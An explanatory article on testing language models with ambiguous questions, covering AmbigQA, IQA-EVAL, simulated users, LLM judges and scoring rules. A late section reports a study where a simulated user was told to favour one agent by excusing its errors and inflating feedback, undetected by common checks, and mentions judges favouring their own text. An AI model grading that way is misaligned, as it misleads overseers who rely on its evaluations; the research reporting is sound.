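# Evaluating language models on ambiguous questions when clarifying questions are allowed

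## Ambiguous questions and the tests built on them

An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable interpretation, and each interpretation has its own correct answer. For example, the answer to "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" could be Merry Clayton, who sang the part on the Rolling Stones' 1969 recording, or Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour from 1989 to 2015. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) records both answers to this question, which is a real Google search. A person could ask a clarifying question, such as "on the record, or live?", to find out which interpretation the user has in mind. Most tests of language models don't allow this. In these single-shot tests, the model gives one reply, and the tester compares it with a reference answer, the answer that human annotators recorded as correct. Interactive tests allow a longer exchange, and in many of them the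 model may ask a clarifying question first.

If the answer key for the singer question lists only Merry Clayton, a model that replies "Lisa Fischer" gets no credit, even if the user meant the singer in concert. A model that replies "Merry Clayton" gets full credit, though nothing in the question showed that the user meant the record. A model that asks whether the user means the record or the concert scores zero, the same as a model that names a singer at random. Adding Lisa Fischer to the key gives full credit for either name but still none for asking. Picking the intended interpretation at random and keeping it hidden doesn't help either, because a model that always says "Merry Clayton" would be right about half the time and a model that asks would never be right.

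Ordinary question sets contain many underspecified questions, which leave out something a reader needs to settle the interpretation. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, ran a classifier over four widely used sets to find them. The share it flagged ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. The paper's title is one of the underspecified questions. The answer key lists Manchester City, while OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City. If "the championship" means the second division of English football, which is called the Championship, the model's answer is defensible and the key is wrong.

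Huang and colleagues then had models rewrite the underspecified questions so that each pointed clearly to its recorded answer, and repeated the test with the rewritten questions. Scores rose in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o's score on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, measured by word overlap with the recorded answer. The rewriting model could see that answer, so the gain is an upper bound, and the classifier matched the existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, a fair part of what looks like ignorance on these tests seems to come from models answering a different interpretation of the question from the one the recorded answer fits.

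### AmbigQA

AmbigQA remains the standard dataset for research on clarifying questions. (Strictly, AmbigQA is the task and AmbigNQ is the dataset, but later papers call both AmbigQA.) Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions that pairs each search with a short answer from Wikipedia. Earlier work had treated each question as having one answer, although any two annotators gave the same answer only 49.2% of the time on the test questions.

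Crowd workers received a question and a search box that covered English Wikipedia. They looked for every plausible answer, and when they found several, they rewrote the question once for each, changing as few words as possible. The singer question became one question about "the recorded version", paired with Merry Clayton, and another about the song "on tour", paired with Lisa Fischer. Some questions, such as when the new season of Family Guy comes out, have answers that depend on when they are asked. For these, the workers wrote versions for at most the three latest events before 2018. In the development and test portions, two workers annotated each question, and a third checked and combined their lists if they differed. In the training portion, one worker annotated each question alone.

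Of the checked questions, 51% in the development portion and 56% in the test portion had several answers. The figure for the training portion was 47%, probably because a single worker overlooks some interpretations. Two workers on the same question often produced different lists. Their agreement was 60.8 on a scale where identical lists score 100, and the checkers had to change something for 24% of questions. The number of interpretations found therefore depends partly on how hard somebody looks. For example, even the rewritten singer question about the tour has more than one answer, because Sasha Allen took over the part on tour in 2016, before the dataset's cut-off date.

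Still, the new lists were a clear improvement on the old NQ-open answers. For 29.4% of development questions, the new list did not contain the NQ-open answer. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these questions and judged the new answers correct in 92% of them. Many of the disagreements were only about wording, but in 22% the old answer was wrong. For example, the old answer to who entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame first was John Fitch, who entered in 2006, although Thomas Edison had entered in 1973.

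Min and colleagues designed AmbigQA for systems that return all the answers at once, each with its rewritten question, so that the user is spared a round of clarification. Later researchers saw that each rewritten question could also serve as the hidden intention of an imaginary user.

That use has a weakness, because the annotators had only the text of each search and nobody knows what the person who typed it wanted. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, call the searcher's actual intent "impossible to reconstruct after the fact". In a test built on AmbigQA, the experimenters assign the "intended" interpretation, and an obscure one can count as much as an obvious one. For "How long do contestants get to answer on Jeopardy?", the dataset lists five seconds for a regular question, 30 seconds for the final round and 15 seconds for the online test that would-be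 contestants take. Answering "five seconds" would satisfy nearly everybody who asks, but if the experimenters draw one of the three at random, it fails two times in three. Such random draws probably make clarifying questions look more useful than real searchers would find them. The lists can also omit obvious interpretations. For the film of Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer, they give 1948 and 1998 but not the famous television special of 1964.

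### Kinds of ambiguity

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous questions by what they leave open. Their six main kinds, with one example of each, are these:

| What is open | Question | Possible interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| A shared name | Who is Ben Stone? | Several unrelated characters |
| The version | Who played Annie? | The versions of 1982, 1999 and 2014 |
| The time | Who was the president? | Any year |
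| The place | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? | The United States or the United Kingdom |
| The scope | Where did fighting happen in WWI? | Europe, the Western Front or a single battle |
| The wording | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? | A literal translation or the cultural symbol |

The singer question belongs under version, since the song exists as a record and as a live number. Shared names are not the typical source of ambiguity, although two people with the same name are the textbook example. When Min and colleagues classified 100 AmbigQA questions under their own headings, unclear references to people and things accounted for 23%, and unclear references to events for 39%. For instance, Meredith and Derek in Grey's Anatomy marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so a question about the season of their wedding has two answers. Su and Cardie found that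 when models explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited shared names more often than human annotators did, and scope much less often.

Scope's place on the list is open to dispute. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. By this definition, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta exclude each other, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. Using this definition, they found 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier work had wrongly flagged as ambiguous. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and the recorded answers are a peak, a state and a country.

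The stricter rule suits an interactive test well, because a model that asks whether the user wants the peak or the state wastes a message when one short sentence could give both. But the rule would also remove most cases like the First World War question, where "Europe" is a true answer that is of little use to someone who wanted the name of a battle.

### Three roles and one conversation

An interactive test needs someone to reply to the clarifying question, and hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Language models therefore usually fill all three roles in these tests. The assistant is the model being evaluated. The simulated user, which is sometimes a simpler program, plays the person who asked the original question. The judge is a model that grades the answer or the whole conversation.

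In the set-up of Baan and colleagues, the assistant sees only the original question. The simulated user also receives the rewritten question, as a secret. It is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks, never to reveal the final answer, and to say "I don't know" if the assistant's question is unhelpful or impossible to answer. The judge receives the question, the assistant's answer and the reference answer, which it must treat as true regardless of its own knowledge.

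Suppose the experimenters pick the tour interpretation of the singer question. The simulated user's secret is then "Who was the female singer on Gimme Shelter on tour?", and the reference answer is Lisa Fischer. The conversation opens with the original question, which mentions neither the record nor the tour. The assistant asks whether the user means the studio recording or the live performances. The simulated user checks its secret and replies that it means the live performances. The assistant answers "Lisa Fischer", and the judge marks this correct because it matches the reference answer. Baan and colleagues would count four turns, since they treat every message as a turn. Other papers count a question and its reply together as one turn.

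The same conversation can go wrong in several ways. An assistant that answers "Merry Clayton" without asking fails when the experimenters have picked the tour, but would pass if they had picked the recording. Some tests accept an answer to any listed interpretation, so this answer would pass either way. An assistant that asks "Do you mean the song by the Rolling Stones?" gets a yes, which doesn't tell it whether the user means the recording or the tour. An assistant may also ask the right question, learn that the user means the tour, and still not know who sang there.

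Baan and colleagues report an actual conversation in which a clarifying question missed the right option but still led to an accepted answer. The user's question was who plays the queen on Game of Thrones. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, asked whether the user meant Daenerys Targaryen or Cersei Lannister. The simulated user replied that it was asking about Margaery Tyrell. The assistant then named Natalie Dormer, and the judge accepted the answer. A single-shot test would not have let the user supply the missing option. However, the researchers had shown Qwen ten of its own draft answers and told it to choose between answering, asking and declining. Without such prompting, the models they tested asked or declined on only about 3% of questions.

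### Who asks and who answers

"Interactive question answering" also refers to a different design that is easily confused with the one above. In *IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the simulated user asks the follow-up questions and the assistant supplies facts. The simulated user starts with a full question, which in the main experiments is a multiple-choice question from the exam collection MMLU. It is prompted to ask the assistant one sub-question at a time and, once it knows enough, to say which option is correct. The assistant responds only to the latest message, so each sub-question must include all the necessary information.

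When the assistant asks the questions, it has to find out which interpretation the user means, whereas when the user asks them, the assistant has to provide facts the user lacks. Under the IQA-EVAL design, where the user asks, a simulated user with the Gimme Shelter question could ask who sang on the 1969 record, then who sang it on tour, and draw its own conclusion. The assistant could answer both questions correctly without noticing that the original question was ambiguous.

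Researchers report accuracy and conversation length in both designs, but the results also need to be interpreted differently. In Li and colleagues' design, a short conversation suggests that the assistant quickly gave the user what it needed. When the assistant asks the questions, the shortest conversations come from a model that always guesses instead of asking. Turn counts therefore can't be meaningfully compared across the two designs, even if both use ambiguous questions, as some of the later IQA-EVAL experiments do.

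### Underspecified requests in real use

Conversation logs suggest that people very often leave things out of their requests. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, analysed 249,834 conversations held between April 25 and May 9, 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. It found friction, defined as anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of them. Of the conversations with friction, 18.8% had it because the user said too little, and in another 42.0% the user said too little and the model then misread the request. Together these two groups make up about three in ten of all the conversations. On a six-point scale of how precisely users word their requests, the most common score was 2, a general direction without precision.

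A language model produced the labels behind these figures. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only grouped results and could not check individual Claude.ai conversations. They had adjusted the labelling instructions until the model and humans agreed on every conversation in samples of ten from another source, which is weak support for figures quoted to a tenth of a per cent. The data also exclude Anthropic's coding and office agents.

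*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller sample of 500 queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A model labelled more than 75% of them as underspecified and 75% as having more than one valid answer. Not all of these queries are ambiguous in the AmbigQA sense. For 89 of the 500, the number of valid answers was infinite, and no clarifying question could narrow such an open request to one reference answer. The Claude.ai conversations also include much drafting, debugging and advice, where a judge would have no recorded answer to compare with.

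Real users also do a lot of the clarifying themselves. In about half of the conversations with friction that Shao and colleagues studied, the user tried to repair the misunderstanding by correcting the model or adding missing information, and 61.8% of these attempts led to a productive outcome.

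## IQA-EVAL: a language model plays the user and grades the conversation

People often correct a chatbot that misunderstands them, but a test that scores a single reply doesn't capture this. IQA-EVAL, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, was an early attempt to evaluate the conversation without paying human users. A language model plays the user, questions the assistant, chooses a final answer and then grades the assistant's part in the conversation.

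The method builds on a 2023 study in which Mina Lee and colleagues had people answer exam questions with an assistant's help. The participants did not always prefer the more accurate assistant, which a single-shot test could not have revealed. But Li and colleagues estimated that using human users in their own main experiment, with five assistants and more than 1,000 questions, would have cost $5,000.

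### From the first query to the ratings

Li and colleagues created their simulated user by prompting a model, without extra training. The prompt first assigns a role ("You are mimicking a human") and a task, choosing the correct answer to a given question. It then instructs the simulated user to ask one self-contained sub-question per message and, once it can answer the question, to end the conversation by writing "So, the answer is" and a letter.

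*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a later study that tested this prompt against real people, includes a question that shows how a conversation might go. A number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the user must pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. The simulated user might list the four options and ask which whole numbers round to 500. If the assistant replies that 450 to 549 do, the simulated user can pick 559 and stop. If the reply is unclear, the simulated user can send another query.

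The same model then becomes the judge. It rereads the conversation and rates the assistant. Li and colleagues report four measures:

- Helpfulness is the judge's rating, out of five, of how much the assistant's replies helped the user to answer the question.
- Fluency is the judge's rating, also out of five, of how clear and natural the replies were.
- Number of queries is the number of messages the simulated user sends to the assistant before it gives its final answer. A query and its reply make one turn.
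- Accuracy is the share of conversations in which the simulated user's final answer is correct.

The assistant never submits an answer of its own. In the rounding example, an assistant that gave the wrong range would still get credit if the simulated user ignored it and picked 559. An assistant that explained rounding perfectly would get no credit if the simulated user misread the explanation.

### Agreement with human ratings

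To check the method, Li and colleagues used 3,641 conversations from the earlier study, in which 331 people worked through multiple-choice questions with an assistant and then rated it. The correlation between these ratings and the ones their model gave after its own simulated conversations was about 0.5 to 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. When the model rated the real human conversations instead, the correlation fell to about 0.3 to 0.4.

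One would expect the reverse, since two raters should agree more when they rate the same conversation. Part of the explanation may be that individual ratings are very noisy. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on a maths problem or a document. Among pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, 85.3% gave the interaction different ratings, and 55.9% differed by more than one point out of ten. Averaging removes much of this noise, so a correlation between group averages is usually higher than one between single conversations. Dou and colleagues therefore report their main correlations for 27 groups of conversations on each task.

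The higher figure could also partly reflect how the model behaves as a user. If a poor assistant leads the simulated user into a bad conversation, the rating will be low even if the model is a mediocre judge. The lower figures are therefore the relevant ones for the model's role as a judge alone. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 means that the model's ratings account for only 9% to 16% of the variation in people's ratings.

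The comparison also covers few questions. Chang and colleagues point out that the earlier study used only 30, so its 3,641 conversations average about 120 per question. That is plenty for comparing assistants on those questions, but it is weak evidence of how the simulated user would behave on others.

### Personas

A model told to mimic "a human" plays much the same person each time, whereas the 331 annotators had different habits and wanted different things from an assistant. Li and colleagues therefore gave the model personas, short descriptions of the kind of person to play, to represent the annotators better as a group. This significantly raised the correlation with human ratings.

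Dou and colleagues later extended the idea by writing a profile for each individual. They had GPT-4o read a real conversation and extract what the person knew, what they wanted, how long their messages were, how they gave feedback and whether they made grammatical mistakes. A second instance of GPT-4o then played that person in a conversation with the same assistant. Profiles raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. The figures without profiles were close to those from IQA-EVAL.

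These gains support the use of personas, but they probably overstate what a tester could expect with a new model. Each profile came from the conversation whose rating the simulation was meant to reproduce, so it may have contained hints about how that conversation went. For instance, a note that the student "struggles" with a concept could reflect a tutor who explained it badly. Li and colleagues' personas describe types of people, which makes such leaks less likely.

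### Results on AmbigQA

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues used harder questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one article, and from AmbigQA, the collection of ambiguous Google searches. On AmbigQA, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played the user and five models from 2022 and 2023 played the assistant, including Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and Zephyr, a small open model from Hugging Face.

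| Assistant | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with interaction | Change | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.72 | +0.09 | 1.06 |
| Claude | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 | 1.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 1.89 |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 0.52 | +0.23 | 1.79 |
| Zephyr | 0.31 | 0.45 | +0.14 | 1.03 |

Four of the five assistants score higher with interaction than alone. Llama 2 gains the most, and GPT-3.5 loses slightly. The ranking also changes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score almost the same when they answer alone, but 12 points apart when a simulated user questions them. If the questions were split evenly between the two collections, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about two points. Chance could then easily explain GPT-3.5's small loss, but not the gap between it and GPT-4.

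GPT-3.5 gave the final answer in all of these conversations, and it can answer 62% of the questions without help. The results therefore don't establish that conversation helps weak models most or that single-shot tests underrate them.

### A score that belongs to two models

Llama 2's accuracy rises from 0.29 to 0.52 when GPT-3.5 plays the user, but GPT-3.5 scores 0.62 when it answers alone. Zephyr lowers GPT-3.5's accuracy by 17 points, Claude leaves it unchanged, and only GPT-4 improves it. The accuracy after a conversation therefore reflects both models, and for the weaker assistants most of the apparent gain probably comes from GPT-3.5's knowledge.

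A little arithmetic gives a sense of how much. Suppose that the simulated user adopts the assistant's answer on a share *w* of the questions, regardless of whether it is right, and gives its own answer on the rest. If the assistant's accuracy alone is *a*, the pair's accuracy will be

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × 0.62.

Llama 2's result fits this formula if GPT-3.5 adopted its answers about 30% of the time, and Zephyr's fits if GPT-3.5 adopted its answers about 55% of the time. If this is right, the score with interaction depends on the assistant's persuasiveness as well as its accuracy. Llama 2 and Zephyr score nearly the same alone, and Zephyr could have finished seven points lower just because GPT-3.5 adopted its answers more often.

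The formula fails for GPT-4. No mixture of 0.62 and 0.63 can produce 0.72, so the two models together must have answered questions that one or other of them got wrong alone. GPT-3.5 may have recognised GPT-4's good answers, or its queries may have drawn out answers that the original question did not. Either way, this is the best evidence in the table that interaction measures something the single-shot scores do not.

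Li and colleagues' prompt makes the problem worse by telling the simulated user to finish "if you know the answer", a condition the model can meet from memory. Chang and colleagues wrote a prompt that lets the simulated user finish only if its question "is answered by this conversation". That instruction is better, but it can't remove the answer from the model's memory, and a model with the answer in memory may steer the conversation towards it without being told to.

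Real people also bring knowledge to a conversation, and a test of how well they do with an assistant ought to include it, but the test should also measure the user alone. Chang and colleagues tested people alone, people with an assistant, and the assistant alone on questions from the exam collection MMLU. On high-school maths, people alone got 41% right, GPT-4o alone got 85%, and people who went straight to GPT-4o got 70%. Together, these figures show that the assistant helped a great deal but that people still did not get its full benefit. The IQA-EVAL results allow the same comparison only because GPT-3.5 happened to be one of the five assistants.

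The human data also suggest that GPT-3.5 too readily accepted answers from a weak assistant. Its accuracy fell from 0.62 alone to 0.45 with Zephyr, so it must have lost at least 27% of the questions it could answer alone, and more if Zephyr helped it with any others. In Chang and colleagues' study, people who had first answered a question correctly alone changed to a wrong answer only 10% of the time after using an assistant. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and both assistants in that study were better than Zephyr. On questions about moral scenarios, though, the study's weaker assistant, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 49% of the time, while people alone were right 79%. People who used it still scored 72% to 74%, and even that drop could be due to chance.

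Changing the model that plays the user would change all five scores in the AmbigQA table. A stronger model would probably raise the weak assistants' scores most, until they were hardly distinguishable from those of the good assistants. Comparing assistants from different years would therefore require keeping the same simulated user, even after it is obsolete. Baan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having the assistant give the final answer, while the simulated user only clarifies the question.

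### A test against real users

Chang and colleagues also checked whether the IQA-EVAL prompt predicts how well real people do. They set aside 159 of the 396 questions in their study and had GPT-4o play the user in ten conversations per question with each assistant. They then compared the share of simulated users who got each question right with the share of people who did.

They compare the method with four others. Two involve no conversation. The assistant receives the full question and options, and its own accuracy serves as the prediction. In one version it replies freely, and in the other it sees five sample questions with their answers and may reply only with a letter. The third method is Chang and colleagues' own prompt, and the fourth uses the same prompt with GPT-4o fine-tuned on the real conversations from the other 237 questions.

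| Prediction of people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o as assistant | Correlation, Llama 3.1 8B as assistant | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Assistant alone, free reply | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IQA-EVAL prompt | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Chang and colleagues' prompt, no training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
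| Chang and colleagues' prompt, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The IQA-EVAL prompt predicted people's accuracy much better than the letter-only test did. But simulating the conversation was hardly better than skipping it and letting the assistant reply freely when the assistant was GPT-4o, and clearly worse when it was Llama. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o has more knowledge than Llama or most of the people in the study, so when it plays the user, it can reach the right answer in conversations where a person would have gone wrong. Before training, Chang and colleagues saw this pattern in their own prompt, which produced far too many questions that every simulated user got right, because the model did not reproduce human mistakes.

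The IQA-EVAL prompt correlated better with people than Chang and colleagues' untrained prompt, even though its stopping rule was worded more loosely. Training the simulated user on real conversations made a much larger difference than the choice of prompt. After training, its opening messages also had roughly three times as much overlap in short phrases with real ones as they did under the IQA-EVAL prompt. But such training data is expensive, and Chang and colleagues' data covers only three subjects. Nobody in their study had a private interpretation of an ambiguous question, so the results don't show how well either prompt would predict people on AmbigQA.

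### Do stronger models need fewer turns?

Li and colleagues take their results as a sign that stronger assistants need fewer turns. GPT-4 fits this pattern, with the highest accuracy and only 1.06 queries per conversation, but Zephyr has the lowest accuracy and the fewest queries, 1.03.

Across the five assistants, the number of queries and accuracy with interaction are almost uncorrelated (−0.09). Without Zephyr the correlation is −0.84, which is strong but based on only four models. If the two quantities were unrelated, four models would still show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 16% of the time. There is also no reason to leave Zephyr out except that it contradicts the claim.

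The simulated user, GPT-3.5, stops asking questions once it accepts an answer, and a confident wrong answer can end the conversation as quickly as a correct one. This probably explains Zephyr's short conversations. A low number of queries doesn't show whether the accepted answer was correct, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. Later tests combine the two measures by subtracting a penalty from the score for each turn.

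An average of 1.03 also means that hardly any conversation went beyond one exchange. If every conversation had at least one query, then at most 3% of those with Zephyr and 6% of those with GPT-4 had a second. Because the simulated user must include all the necessary information in each query, its opening message can be the original question. The "interaction" is then a single answer that another model accepts or rejects. People behaved differently in Chang and colleagues' study, where the user restated the question almost word for word, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations.

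The simulated user's short conversations on AmbigQA don't show that the assistants resolved the ambiguity, because the IQA-EVAL prompt has no place for a hidden interpretation of the question. Suppose the simulated user asks who the female singer on Gimme Shelter is, and the assistant names Merry Clayton. A person who had heard the song in concert would object, but a simulated user that has only the question has no reason to, and can accept the name and stop.

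### Ratings and self-favouring

The helpfulness ratings add little on AmbigQA because they are all near 4.9 out of 5. They barely separate assistants whose accuracy with interaction ranges from 0.45 to 0.72, and their small differences rank the models in a different order from accuracy. That is not necessarily a fault, since people also sometimes prefer the less accurate assistant. People also gave similar scores to seven of nine assistants in the document-writing task of Dou and colleagues. But a judge that rates nearly every conversation as excellent, including those with an assistant that made the user's answers worse, can't help anyone choose between models.

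When GPT-3.5 was also the assistant, the same model wrote the queries, answered them and graded the replies. Language models used as judges sometimes favour text they have written, and a simulated user might similarly accept replies in its own style too readily. The AmbigQA results show no obvious sign of this. Such a user would stop early, but GPT-3.5 sent more queries to itself than to any other assistant and ended with slightly lower accuracy than it had alone. In the comparison with human ratings, Li and colleagues obtained high correlations with either GPT-4 or Claude as the user, so that agreement does not depend on one company's model.

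Dou and colleagues directly tested whether language models favour themselves when grading. They had five models rate assistants in conversations with real people, compared these ratings with the people's own, and found that none of the five was too generous to itself. This is reassuring about the judge, but it doesn't test the simulated user, because real people held those conversations. A simulated user can favour an assistant before the grading, by overlooking its mistakes or accepting a poor answer without a follow-up.

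Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether the usual checks would detect such behaviour. They took real sessions in which people had built things like web apps and games with AI agents, and replayed them with a simulated user. In one version, they told it to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of four sets of checks from earlier studies, including one adapted from *SimulatorArena*, gave the biased simulated user a reliably lower score than the normal one. Zhou and colleagues did detect the favouritism with their own set of checks, which includes comparing the simulated ranking of the agents with a trusted reference ranking. Building software is very different from answering trivia questions, but the result is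 a reason not to treat a good correlation with people as proof of fairness. A simulated user can agree reasonably well with people overall and still favour one assistant, which matters most when the scores are close.

### The double role in later tests

Researchers still use one model as both user and grader, though they have moved on from the models that Li and colleagues tested. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes this practice as part of the dominant approach to testing agents, in fields from customer service to clinical diagnosis. For that study, 451 people took the simulated user's place on 165 tasks, and researchers used the results to assess 31 simulators. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also questions whether success with simulated users predicts success with real ones.

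Li and colleagues compared their simulated user with people before using it to rank assistants, which many later testers have not done. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends always treating the simulated user as part of the measuring instrument and validating it before relying on its conversations. For IQA-EVAL, that would mean repeating the comparison whenever another model replaces GPT-3.5, and also running it on ambiguous questions, since the original comparison used multiple-choice exam questions.

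## How a judge decides that an answer is correct

IQA-EVAL's judge rates a whole conversation by impression, while Baan and colleagues ask their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, only whether the assistant gave the reference answer. It must return one sentence of reasoning and a yes or no verdict. The prompt conveys the user's intended interpretation only through the reference answer. If the experimenters have picked the tour as the intended meaning of the Gimme Shelter question, the only correct answer the judge sees is Lisa Fischer.

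The judge's verdict is yes only if the assistant states the reference answer as its main claim, though a different date format or a variant of a name is fine. The verdict is no if the reply is too vague to count as an answer or mentions the right answer only in passing, for instance "as one item in a list".

### Why word matching fails

Older tests leave this decision to a program that compares words. Exact match requires the reply to be identical to the reference. Word overlap, usually reported as F1, gives partial credit by the formula

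2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the reference).

Both measures suit systems that reply with only a name. Reference answers in AmbigQA average 2.5 words, but the replies Baan and colleagues collected ranged from an average of 47 words for Gemini to 150 for OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A correct 47-word reply that contains "Merry Clayton" once has an overlap score of 4 ÷ 49, or 0.08, and a 150-word one scores 0.03.

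Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check 141 answers to factual questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Searching for the reference answer anywhere in the reply rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. This looser method can also fail on ambiguous questions. For example, "Lisa Fischer, not Merry Clayton, sang it on tour" contains both names, so it passes for either interpretation.

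Word overlap can understate accuracy even when models are asked to follow a format. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told models to end with "Final answer:" and scored what followed. On tasks where the answer is in a given passage, word overlap understated the accuracy of 13 models by 12 to 31 points. Google's Gemma 3 models nearly always followed the format, but their accuracy was among the most understated, often because they wrote too much after the colon. The comparison was with a language model's judgments, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 labels.

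### Which interpretations count

When a question has *n* interpretations, each with a different reference answer, a judge may recognise each answer reliably, but it may still be unclear which answers should earn credit.

- One-intent accuracy is the share of answers that are correct for the one interpretation the user meant. The experimenters pick that interpretation at random, so an assistant that always gives the same listed answer will be right one time in *n*.
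- Any-intent accuracy is the share of answers that are correct for at least one interpretation. The same assistant will be right every time.
- Answer-set scoring compares all the answers an assistant produces with all the references.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, use answer-set scoring. They imagine *n* users who type the same question, each with a different interpretation. If the assistant asks a clarifying question, every user replies to it and receives a separate final answer. The score is again an F1, but it counts answers instead of words. Precision is the share of the assistant's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference answers that the assistant gave.

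This rule is stricter for an assistant that asks a clarifying question. Each of its final answers must match the reference answer of the user who received it, and a user who cannot answer the clarifying question counts as a failure. An assistant that answers directly may submit up to *n* sampled answers, and nobody checks which user each one was for. Zhang and colleagues set the higher standard because they want assistants to connect each interpretation with the right answer.

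### Three assistants and one question

Suppose three assistants receive the Gimme Shelter question. The first always replies "Merry Clayton". The second replies that Merry Clayton sang on the record and Lisa Fischer on tour. The third asks which the user means and, if it gets a reply, names the right singer. The experimenters pick the record or the tour with equal probability. Only the third assistant's score depends on whether the test is interactive, so that assistant has two columns.

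| Scoring rule | Guesses | Lists both | Asks, single-shot | Asks, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-intent, lists rejected | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-intent, lists accepted | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any-intent, lists rejected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any-intent, lists accepted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer set (F1) | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a single-shot test with one-intent scoring and no credit for lists, the guesser wins and the other two assistants tie at zero. Allowing a reply to the clarifying question moves the third assistant from joint last to first. Under any-intent scoring, however, it can only tie with the guesser, which earns full marks without showing that it knows of Lisa Fischer. The guesser's 0.67 in the last row comes from perfect precision and a recall of one half. If it submitted two sampled answers and happened to produce both names, it would score 1.

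How the judge treats lists changes the ranking of the assistants as much as interaction does. The second assistant's reply would satisfy either user without a further message, yet a judge that followed Baan and colleagues' wording literally would reject it. The rule is reasonable because an assistant could otherwise get credit by naming everyone who ever sang with the Rolling Stones. But it doesn't distinguish a list of guesses from a list that labels each answer with its interpretation.

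Other graders score replies that list several candidate answers differently. Feng and colleagues' scoring form gives such a reply a starting score of 0.25. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, classifies a hedged reply as "not attempted" if it names several candidates without choosing one. The grading prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) accepts any reply that fully includes the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), human raters score a reply with several candidates on its content and treat a reply that only asks for clarification as an abstention, so they would at least not mark the third assistant wrong in a single-shot test.

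These differences affect many replies. Baan and colleagues read two small models' replies to 33 ambiguous questions and found that between 24% and 30% of the replies gave more than one answer.

### What the gaps between scores measure

Baan and colleagues ran six models on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA's development set, after removing 170 on which annotators disagreed about whether the question was ambiguous. About 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous, with three interpretations on average. They scored single-shot answers by both the one-intent and the any-intent rule. They also ran a disambiguation oracle, which gives the model a question rewritten to fit the chosen interpretation, or the original wording if the question is unambiguous.

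| Model | One-intent | One-intent with oracle | Any-intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% | 75.6% |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3% | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 52.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 36.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 43.2% |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7% | 25.2% | 32.4% |

The gap between the first two columns estimates how much a model could gain from a perfect clarifying question. Gemini gains 9.6 points. The oracle changes nothing on unambiguous questions, so the whole gain comes from the ambiguous ones, where it is about 16 points. Qwen3-8B gains only 0.6 points, or about 11 questions out of 1,832, which could easily be chance. Telling Qwen3-8B what the user means hardly helps, because it often lacks the knowledge to answer. If we measured only its final accuracy, clarifying questions would wrongly seem useless.

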